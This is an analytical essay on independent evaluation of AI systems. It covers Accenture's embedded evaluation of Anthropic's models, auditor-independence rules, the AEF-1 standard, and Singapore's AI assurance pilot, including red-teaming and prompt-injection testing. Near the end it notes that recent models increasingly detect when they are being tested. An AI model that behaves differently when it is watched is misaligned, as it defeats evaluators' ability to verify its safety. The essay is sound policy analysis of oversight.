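Under the plan in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluations. Its evaluators will red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Faculty was a British startup with about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it in January, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026).

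Anthropic calls evaluators who work inside an AI company "embedded evaluators". They are to have access comparable to an employee's, rather than the black-box access that most outsiders get. They can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and question staff. They could therefore discover that the company had noticed a fault and released the model anyway, which black-box testing would not reveal.

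Anthropic and Accenture each "expect to invest" at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) calls this a commitment, which is stronger than Anthropic's wording. This money is an investment in capacity, not a fee.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company will pay for the work directly, although it says pooled or government money would be better.

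Anthropic also uses evaluators other than Accenture. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and was then in early talks with several other organisations.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

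The two companies had announced a commercial partnership nine months before the evaluation agreement. Accenture was to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and give tens of thousands of its developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic called this its largest deployment. The companies also set up a joint business group, with its own teams for selling and installing Claude, and launched a product for chief information officers who want to use Claude Code across their engineering departments.

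Anthropic and Accenture planned more products for regulated industries, including one to help banks and insurers automate compliance work. Accenture could therefore advise an insurer buying a claims agent, recommend Claude, and also be the main outside source of evidence that Claude is safe.

A critical finding could cost Accenture money even if Anthropic never threatened its fee. Suppose a consulting firm earns $20 million a year for evaluating a model and makes a profit of $40 million on projects that use it. If a critical report led clients to cancel a quarter of those projects, the firm would lose $10 million in profit. Paying the evaluation fee from a common pool would protect the $20 million, but the firm would still lose the $10 million.

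Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This makes Accenture less dependent on Claude, since it can sell clients OpenAI's models instead. But it also means a company with employee-like access to Anthropic does business with Anthropic's main competitor.

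Accenture could reduce the conflict by separating Faculty from the staff who sell Claude. The purchase brought them closer, since Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer. A buyer reading a Faculty report should ask whether the evaluators' pay depends on Accenture's sales and who outside Faculty could comment on the draft.

### The rules for financial auditors

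US law restricts a similar conflict of interest in auditing. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars a listed company's auditor from also selling it certain services, including bookkeeping, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audit and acting as its management. The auditor may still sell tax advice and some other services if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

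Under this law, the client still pays for its own audit, but a committee of independent directors has to hire the auditor, set the fee and oversee the work. The law also bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year.

Accenture's main conflict is that it buys Claude from Anthropic and sells Claude projects to other companies. The list of banned services wouldn't cover this, because it covers what an auditor sells to its client. A separate rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, fits better. Under that rule, an auditor generally loses its independence if it has a direct business relationship with its client, although it may buy the client's products as an ordinary consumer. Accenture's use of Claude Code might fall within that exception, but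 selling a product jointly with Anthropic almost certainly wouldn't.

The SEC has enforced this rule in a case much like Accenture's. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the software company PeopleSoft while its consultants were installing PeopleSoft's software for other businesses, and the two companies marketed their services together. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from accepting new listed audit clients for six months.

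These rules apply only to audits of financial statements, so Accenture isn't breaking them by evaluating Claude. But regulators in that older field came to treat joint selling as incompatible with independence, even when the auditor gave the client no advice.

### The case for paying an evaluator to work inside

The best argument for the arrangement is that it gives the evaluator access. An outsider with no ties to Anthropic would be more impartial but could miss what happens before release. Anthropic also says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement can examine that material and publish a conclusion about it.

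Accenture also knows how large businesses use AI, which specialist laboratories may not know. An evaluator who has seen staff approve an agent's proposals without reading them might test for failures that a researcher would overlook.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written two days before the Accenture announcement, argued that METR had too few staff and too little independence to check a company like Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Accenture can hire and train many more evaluators than a nonprofit can, and it doesn't have to wait for legislators to design a funding system. But Anthropic could end Accenture's access just as easily as METR's.

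Anthropic disclosed that it was paying, whereas the public report on Evolv's scanners never mentioned Evolv's sponsorship. A buyer who knows about the payment can give a favourable finding less weight, but the disclosure doesn't show how much less.

The access argument is a stronger reason to embed evaluators than to choose Accenture. METR has employee-like access to Anthropic but doesn't have a business selling Claude. Accenture's advantage is its capacity, which will be more useful if METR or another evaluator can repeat some of Accenture's work.

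### Who controls publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

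The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators would take what they learned to a rival. They discussed having their own employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The restriction on working at two companies seems reasonable, but having observers present could make it harder for staff to speak candidly with evaluators, and those candid conversations are one of the main benefits of working inside a company.

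The dispute is hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. An evaluator may need to describe how a safeguard works to explain why it misses some attacks. A person familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that its past evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish. But it reserves the right to check and approve reports by new firms until those firms are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports, and said that it normally cuts only confidential details and that evaluators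 may tell readers when the cuts are large.

Anthropic's exception for new firms may apply to Accenture, which only became its evaluator in September. If it does, the evaluator with the strongest commercial reason to please Anthropic would also have the least freedom to publish. A buyer should check any Accenture report for a statement of who approved the text.

### The White House accord

On September 29, between the Accenture announcement and the Reuters report, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and includes independent audits. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) reports that companies are to set up their own safety controls and submit them to internal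 and outside review. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the response to them.

The accord doesn't specify who may carry out the outside review, what makes a reviewer independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, whose company sells such reviews and would benefit from stricter rules, points out that two builders could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

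Two arrangements show how wide that range is. Anthropic has given paid evaluators from a commercial partner employee-like access. OpenAI announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin "embedded assessments", and presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers that claim plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors, but says the programme doesn't meet an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. AI safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

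### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve evaluation and research organisations, has tried to define what the accord leaves open. On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement, the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people initially signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run organisations that could win this kind of work, so they too have an interest in the rules.

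The letter refers readers to AEF-1, a standard and checklist the forum published in December 2025. The table compares the main conditions with Accenture's terms at Anthropic and the terms that Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has negotiated with OpenAI.

| Condition | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment: no reward may depend on the findings, and funding should survive criticism | Anthropic pays directly | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
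| Ownership: AI companies may not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it | Separate company, but sells Claude projects and is a very large Claude customer | Independent nonprofit |
| Employment: AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff also work for the builder or a direct competitor | Accenture has partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI screens and approves the staff |
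| Access: equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | Comparable to an employee's | Limited, and OpenAI decides on any requests for more |
| Publication: evaluator has full editorial control, with narrow, time-limited redactions | Anthropic may approve reports by new evaluators | Editorial control, with redactions and a ban on results about unreleased models |

Accenture falls far short of the condition on other business. It could meet the payment condition, which allows a builder to pay an evaluator as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. But the letter also calls for a funding mechanism that makes evaluators confident they will keep their funding after an unflattering report. A direct contract with Anthropic gives Accenture that confidence only if Anthropic can't easily cancel it.

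Transluce is much freer of financial ties, but it has less access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks, its staff will examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and some of OpenAI's private tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, while the forum's letter allows redactions only for narrower reasons. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, but it couldn't get OpenAI to agree to all the conditions in the letter.

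Transluce has partly made up for this by disclosing its terms before starting. It will report which access requests OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Business buyers won't see that version, but OpenAI's managers will know that the committee has seen it.

### Objections to AEF-1

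In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's members are much less independent than they appear. He describes how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, how those charities fund evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether readers would trust an organisation that evaluated oil companies if it had the same ties to BP and Shell.

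His evidence establishes the ties but doesn't show that they changed any finding. He says the ties still matter because public trust depends on independence being visible as well as real. The test he borrows from METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether full disclosure would materially reduce a reasonable outsider's trust in the assessment. Accenture would struggle to pass, because a reader who learned about its Claude sales would probably trust a favourable report less.

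People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman by referring him to the AEF-1 standard, the only response from the forum's side that he reports. His reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), appeared on December 3 and criticises the standard clause by clause.

He first objects to AEF-1's question about employment, and the wording supports him. The question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the builder or its direct competitors, so an evaluator who left the builder last month or is negotiating for a job there could truthfully answer no. In METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's planned stock market listing, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the answer on the checklist was still no. But Bak-Coleman's source for those discussions is the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR appears to have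 disclosed them although no specific question required it. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily add a similar period.

The clause on control requires that the builder "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Bak-Coleman objects that a competitor still could. He is right about this clause, although another would require the evaluator to disclose any shares the competitor holds. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI has chosen as an assessor and Anthropic invested in during 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The forum's open letter is stricter than AEF-1 on this point because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company.

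He also argues that AEF-1's specific questions about conflicts of interest miss many ties to family, friends and colleagues. In his invented example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and then starts an organisation that evaluates it. None of the specific questions would reveal this. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". If the man took this seriously, he would surely disclose his sister's ties to the company, but he would decide for himself what counts as relevant.

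Personal ties are common in this small field. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. Withdrawal would be a severe remedy because few people have the necessary skills. Keeping the people with the closest ties off a particular evaluation would be much less disruptive.

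Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and that it doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. Better disclosure could fix the donor problem. The hope of being invited back is harder to remove, because a builder that admits evaluators voluntarily can choose someone else next time. The forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, but a builder can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason.

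These objections justify revising the checklist, especially the question about employment. AEF-1 can still help a buyer, because Bak-Coleman could find several of his examples only by comparing completed checklists with other public information. Accenture's conflict of interest is more obvious than any in his examples, and the open letter's ban on other significant business would immediately rule out its arrangement.

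### Levels of assurance

Even an evaluator without conflicts of interest can only be as confident as its evidence allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit supports. Its contributors include staff of METR, Transluce and other organisations that do such work.

At the first level, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the most capable. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading builders.

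Auditors at the third level would take still less for granted. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The paper judged in January 2026 that neither level was feasible yet, and recommended research and pilot projects to make them so.

Employee-like access should help Accenture and METR reach the second level, but it wouldn't get them to the fourth, because employees can be deceived too. An evaluator who reads internal documents and interviews staff still can't rule out that someone has withheld a test result or described a training run incorrectly.

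The paper addresses evaluators' impartiality separately from the levels, which don't establish it. It recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. It also warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its system, and recommends that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

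### What a buyer can infer from a safety finding

Suppose Accenture reports that it found no serious safety fault in a Claude model. How much this should reassure the insurer depends on how many faults Accenture would find and how many of those it would report. The figures in the table are all invented. It assumes that 20 of every 100 models have a serious fault and that no evaluator reports a fault that isn't there.

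| Evaluator | Faults it finds | Share of those it reports | Chance of a fault despite a favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with limited access | 40% | All | 13% |
| Embedded, impartial | 80% | All | 5% |
| Embedded, somewhat lenient | 80% | Half | 13% |
| Embedded, very lenient | 80% | A quarter | 17% |

In the first row, the outsider catches 8 of the 20 faulty models. The other 12 get favourable reports along with the 80 sound ones, so 13 percent of the favourable reports are for faulty models. The embedded evaluator finds twice as many faults, so it is more useful than the outsider if it reports more than half of them. Accenture may well do that, but the insurer cannot tell from Accenture's reports alone.

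METR also has employee-like access to Anthropic and will publish its own assessments, so readers can check Accenture's findings against METR's when both examine the same model and risk. If METR reported a serious fault that Accenture had left out, the insurer would have reason to discount Accenture's other favourable findings. Agreement between the two would be reassuring, although both depend on Anthropic for access and might miss the same things.

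An unfavourable finding from Accenture would deserve more weight than a favourable one, because publishing it could hurt Accenture's own sales. If Accenture reported that a model often obeyed instructions hidden in documents, the insurer should ask the claims agent's builder what it had done about the problem before letting the agent read any letters.

A favourable finding can give the insurer information it couldn't get for itself, such as whether Anthropic keeps its promises about safety testing and how well it protects its models from theft. It can't show whether the claims agent pays the right amounts. It also can't show that the agent is safe, because the agent's builder adds instructions, software and permissions to the model. Suppose the evaluators find that Claude resists 98 percent of hidden instructions, and 50 of the insurer's 10,000 letters contain one. On average, one of those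 50 would succeed. If the agent can only propose payments, an adjuster might catch the mistake, but if it can issue them, the money will already have been paid.

The insurer should therefore ask the agent's builder which Claude model the product uses, whether the evaluators tested that version, and which safeguards they examined or left out. It should then add its own hidden instructions to copies of old letters from claimants and run them through the complete agent. The agent should have the same permissions in this test as it would at work, but no real money should be involved.

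## Singapore's pilot: deployers and specialist testers

An insurer can hire a specialist to test a complete claims agent. In 2025 Singapore tried this arrangement in its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI applications with 16 testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation ran the pilot with its parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media and communications regulator.

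Under the ground rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application had to be in use or intended for use. Testers had to examine the whole application, not just the language model inside it or the company's procedures. Each tester had to be a separate organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

### Who chose and paid the testers

Some deployers and testers found each other, and the foundation matched the rest. Each deployer decided which risks mattered most. The foundation and IMDA didn't ask for test results, because they wanted to learn about methods.

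The main report doesn't say who paid the testers. A later FAQ in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) warns that testers may look for paid work, particularly if they have already done a test for free. This implies that some firms in the pilot charged nothing. A firm that tests for free still has a conflict of interest, because it may hope for a paid contract later.

Five of the 17 "deployers" were vendors that planned to supply their applications to other businesses. The other 12 were organisations that would use the applications themselves. One of the vendors, Tookitaki, makes an assistant for investigating money laundering. For a bank that buys the assistant, the builder arranged the pilot's test, as Evolv arranged its own.

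### A hospital's colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, had built an application that reads colonoscopy and laboratory reports, extracts eight key facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should be examined again. The recommendation is supposed to follow US medical guidelines. The hospital hoped eventually to use the application without having staff check every summary, so it chose to test the application's accuracy and its compliance with the guidelines.

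Like the Michigan hospital that tested Epic's sepsis model, it had its own records to test on. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital supplied about 100 anonymised reports, and its specialists wrote down the correct facts and recommendation for each. The testing firm, SoftServe, turned the guidelines into a short program and ran three kinds of check:

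1. It compared the eight facts the application had extracted with the specialists' facts.
2. It compared the application's recommendation with the specialists' recommendation.
3. It looked for contradictions, such as a size for the largest growth in a patient who had none, or a recommendation that didn't follow from the extracted facts.

The error rates are confidential, but SoftServe and the hospital published some of what they learnt. Sometimes the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong, because different findings can lead to the same advice. Testing only the recommendations would have missed these mistakes, which could have led to wrong advice for another patient. The test was also flawed because SoftServe's program left out some unusual cases.

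The hospital changed its instructions to the model so that the application listed the facts in a fixed format, which made them easier to check. SoftServe also suggested showing the passage behind each fact and sending uncertain cases to a person. It is unclear from the case study whether the hospital adopted these suggestions. The whole exercise took about 30 hours of work.

### A bank's emails to wealthy clients

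Standard Chartered, an international bank, tested a tool that drafts emails for its wealth managers to send to clients. The tool combines a client's details and preferences with the bank's investment recommendations and market views. A bad draft could misstate a fact or appear to promise a return, so the bank prioritized accuracy and compliance with its internal rules.

The bank gave its tester, PwC, 20 invented customer profiles with two draft emails for each. Together they created more profiles, including some of unusual customers. An AI judge looked for statements that the source data contradicted or didn't support, and checked each draft against a list of requirements. Human experts scored some of the same drafts to see whether the judge was reliable.

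PwC took many of those requirements from the tool's own instructions. This is a good way to check whether the tool follows the bank's instructions, but it can't reveal a rule the bank forgot to include. PwC also measured how similar the drafts were when the tool wrote to the same client several times, but a tool that made the same mistake every time would score well.

PwC spent about 520 hours on the work and the bank about 100, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025). The AI models cost only a few hundred dollars to run. Legal and risk reviews at both companies took considerable time before testing started.

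The bank received a full report that was not made public. In *Building trust in AI*, PwC describes itself as the tool's independent tester and mentions published findings, but the published case study includes no failure rates or description of what the bank changed. It also carries a disclaimer that nobody should rely on it for any purpose beyond the pilot. Another bank could borrow the test design but would learn almost nothing about how well the tool works.

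### An airport's chatbot

Changi Airport Group used two testers for AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions. One, PRISM Eval, tried to make the chatbot produce harmful content, such as hate speech or help with smuggling. Its software sent about 27,000 hostile prompts and refined them according to the chatbot's replies. An AI judge scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and PRISM Eval counted scores of 3 or higher as failures.

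The other tester, Guardrails AI, simulated ordinary travellers in about 100 conversations on each topic. It checked whether AskMax invented facts, used offensive language or refused questions it could have answered. The last check matters because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score from PRISM Eval.

PRISM Eval planned a first test, a round of improvements and a second test to see whether the improvements had worked. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) gives no scores from either test. It reports that the industry has no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so the airport judged the results by its own expectations. An organisation that sets its threshold after seeing the results can easily choose one it has already met.

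### What the testers learnt

Deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, followed by breaches of regulations or internal rules and by harmful content. Ready-made measures were often poorly suited to these concerns. In an example from the main report, a score that weights every fact in a medical summary equally could still be high when the summary gives the wrong number of polyps. The term "faithfulness" is also ambiguous, according to the report. It can mean either that the source supports an answer or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If the claims agent invented a back injury that wasn't in the medical notes, it would fail the first kind of test but might pass the second.

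The most common difficulty was finding or creating test data, which participants reported in 13 of the 17 cases. They seldom used public benchmarks except to look for general problems such as harmful content. Most wrote test cases for the particular application, simulated unusual situations, or did both.

The main report recommends testing inside the application as well as checking its final answers. A later test of AGILTrust, a tool for analysing misinformation, shows why. When the tool refused a request or returned nothing, the tester often couldn't tell whether the language model, the surrounding software or a safety filter was responsible, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust*. An insurer with that problem wouldn't know which supplier to ask for a fix.

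Most testers used AI judges and had people check them. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of changes before its judges matched the airport's criteria. The hospital's test didn't need a judge, because a simple program can compare two numbers.

### Telling 2 percent from 4 percent

Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred test cases. Suppose the insurer would accept a claims agent that makes a serious mistake on 2 percent of claims, but not one that does so on 4 percent. In a test of 200 claims, the acceptable agent would make four serious mistakes on average and the other would make eight, a difference small enough that chance could easily make the acceptable agent look worse.

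For an agent with a failure rate of p, the number of mistakes in n claims has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). As the test gets larger, the expected gap between the two agents grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only with √n. The number of claims needed is therefore roughly

n = [z(√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₂ − p₁)]²

where p₁ is 0.02, p₂ is 0.04 and z depends on how often the insurer is willing to be wrong. If it accepts a 5 percent chance of rejecting the good agent and a 5 percent chance of accepting the bad one, z is 1.645 and n is about 760. The table gives exact probabilities for tests of four sizes.

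| Claims tested | Reject the agent at | Chance of rejecting a 2% agent | Chance of accepting a 4% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 mistakes | 32% | 23% |
| 200 | 6 mistakes | 21% | 19% |
| 400 | 12 mistakes | 11% | 12% |
| 800 | 23 mistakes | 6% | 4% |

Testing on the insurer's 200 old claims would give the wrong answer about one time in five. At half an hour each, preparing 800 claims would take an adjuster 400 hours. SoftServe and the hospital likewise concluded that they would need about 1,000 reports, rather than 100, to estimate the application's accuracy in real use.

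Comparing two agents takes even more data, because chance affects both results. If one fails on 2 percent of claims and the other on 4 percent, the insurer needs to test each agent on about 1,140 claims to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Giving both agents the same claims reduces that number if they tend to fail on the same ones.

These calculations work only if the test claims are a random sample of the insurer's real work. PRISM Eval's 27,000 prompts were not a sample of travellers' questions, so even a published failure rate wouldn't have shown how often AskMax gives an ordinary visitor a harmful answer.

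To be 99.99 percent confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01 percent of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 random prompts. In a guest article within the main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI mistakenly puts the number at about 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63 percent.

### When the deployer is the client

A deployer that commissions its own test chooses which risks to test, supplies cases from its own work and receives the full results. Epic's and Evolv's customers lacked these advantages. The deployer also has a good reason to want to find failures early, since it will have to deal with them after launch.

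A manager who has promised the board a claims agent by June could drop a difficult test or call a serious failure minor. The insurer can reduce this risk by having its internal audit or risk department hire the tester, set the pass mark in advance and receive the report directly.

Testers also hope for more work, and the foundation tells them that its programme is a chance to meet potential customers. Some testers already had ties to their clients. AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025) describes the testing firm Knovel Engineering as an "industry partner" of the government agency whose software it tested. The ground rules allowed such ties, and this one doesn't show that Knovel was lenient, but a client in that position should have someone else repeat part of the test. The client could also agree in advance not to pay the tester to fix any problems it finds.

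Hiring the tester doesn't give a deployer access to its suppliers' information either. Many deployers in the pilot had built their own applications, so they could show testers the applications' instructions and software, but the underlying language model usually came from another company. The hospital's application, for example, used a version of Claude. An insurer that buys a finished claims agent has even less access and must get the agent's instructions and logs from the builder through its contract.

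### The sandbox and accredited testers

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. The AI Verify Foundation introduces deployers to testers, and each deployer picks a tester after "commercial discussions", according to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*. The two then have three months to finish the test and write a case study. In 2025 the foundation planned to give deployers money to cover part of the testers' fees.

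Md Nur reports in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* that the pilot and the sandbox had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) shows that Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot for doctors and a different tester. Changing testers makes a testing firm less dependent on one client, but the new tester didn't recheck SoftServe's work.

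Test results in the sandbox stay confidential, as they did in the pilot, and taking part does not bring regulatory approval. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that its product went through the programme even if it did badly in the tests. A buyer should ask for the tester's full report.

IMDA has also published testing guides, which it calls starter kits. The first, from January 2026, covers applications such as chatbots. A second, for AI agents, followed on October 14. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026), it covers the tools and information an agent uses, the decisions it makes along the way and whether it stays within its permissions. Suppose the claims agent proposes the right payment but opens another claimant's medical file in the process. Testers would miss the breach if they checked only the final answer, but would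 find it in the agent's logs.

On the same day, the foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had taken part in the pilot. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that accreditation lasts one year and covers only particular kinds of testing. Buyers therefore have to check that a firm's accreditation includes the test they need.

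The foundation charges the firms nothing, so it doesn't lose a fee when it turns one down. The criteria published in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cover technical skill, track record, finances and capacity, but not independence from the client. Accreditation can therefore help the insurer find a competent tester, but the insurer still has to ask about the tester's other business with the builder.

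### The case for testing in-house

Some companies would rather not hire outside testers. In an August 2026 opinion piece for TechRadar, *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, Wang argues that AI companies should build private evaluations around their own users and workflows. He says an agent's quality emerges over long sequences of interactions, and that outsiders who score single answers can't see why a user gave up halfway or came back three days later. Wang co-founded Kaon AI and is its chief operating officer, so he has a business interest in persuading customers to accept AI companies' own evaluations.

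Wang's argument is strongest where the company has information that an outsider can't easily get. The insurer knows which proposals its adjusters changed, which claimants complained and which cases it later reopened. It can also repeat an in-house test whenever the product changes, without negotiating another contract. But much of his article is about user engagement, which is a poor measure for a claims agent. An adjuster might like an agent because it is quick and agreeable, even if it underpays claimants. He also mainly criticizes companies that sell evaluation software, and many of his criticisms don't apply to a specialist who tests a complete application on the client's own cases.

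The main obstacles to in-house testing are cost and skills. PwC's outside test took 520 hours. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, a test of that length would cost $104,000. If a capable in-house tester costs $200,000 a year and could do two such tests in that time, employing one makes financial sense only for a company that needs about two a year. A small insurer with one AI product would do better to hire a firm, even if it could recruit a good tester.

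In-house results are also less convincing to outsiders. The insurer's staff have no stake in the builder's success, so their test of the agent may be more impartial than the builder's. But if a regulator asks whether the insurer treats claimants fairly, that same test becomes first-party evidence, because the insurer is presenting results about itself. As a practical compromise, the insurer could write and run most tests in-house, then pay an outside specialist to recheck a random sample and try attacks the staff hadn't considered.

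### Monitoring after purchase

A test done before purchase can't cover what changes afterwards. The builder may replace the language model, clinics may adopt new forms, and adjusters may stop reading the agent's proposals carefully. Guardrails AI tested AskMax with a copy of the airport's information from a particular date, so the results couldn't cover mistakes in later updates. Kalkar and colleagues argue that verification should continue after deployment and draw on incidents and real-world use. The last of the four steps in IMDA's guide for agents is continuous monitoring and retesting.

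Recent models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which weakens every kind of evaluation. Invented customers and special testing environments, both common in the pilot, could make a test easier to detect.

Rerunning the same old claims every month would reveal many changes in the product, but the insurer needs to sample current work to detect changes in the claims themselves. Each month, it could pick 100 recent claims at random and have an adjuster decide each one without seeing the agent's answer, which would take 50 hours. The sample has to include proposals that staff accepted, since the worst mistakes may be the ones nobody noticed.

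The insurer would need eight months to collect the 800 claims required to distinguish a 2 percent failure rate from a 4 percent one. That is too slow to catch a sudden serious fault, so the insurer should also track complaints, reopened claims and the share of proposals that adjusters change. If that share falls, the agent may have improved or the adjusters may have stopped checking, and the random sample would help show which.

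The 800 claims also have to come from the same version of the agent. If the builder changes the model in the fifth month, the first 400 claims came from the old version and the insurer has to start counting again. The insurer's contract should therefore require the builder to announce such changes in advance.

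## Taking the choice of auditor away from the audited company

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell a package of home loans to investors paid a credit rating agency to grade the package's risk. If one agency wouldn't give it AAA, the top grade, the bank went to another that would, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Investors relied on the grades, and packages of risky loans carried AAA ratings until the housing market collapsed.

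The bank chose and paid its own evaluator, as most AI companies do today. One remedy is to have someone else choose the evaluator. Economists tried this with pollution auditors in India, and the auditors reported much more honestly. The AI laws that US states passed in 2026 mostly regulate evaluators without changing who chooses them.

### Why reputation did not protect investors

Shopping for grades can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 30 percent chance of giving a borderline security an AAA. A bank that must accept the first agency's grade gets an AAA 30 percent of the time, while a bank that can try all three and publish the best grade gets one 66 percent of the time. An agency that wants the bank's next deal also has a reason to give AAAs more often.

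The agencies' need to protect their reputations did not prevent this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) concludes from recent US history that even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight, although reputation gives better incentives when there are few competitors.

One likely reason is that banks chose the agency, so an agency known for strictness could lose business. Investors might not discover that a rating was wrong until years after the agency had collected its fee. Regulators in many countries also used credit ratings in their rules, so some investors needed the rating whether or not they trusted it.

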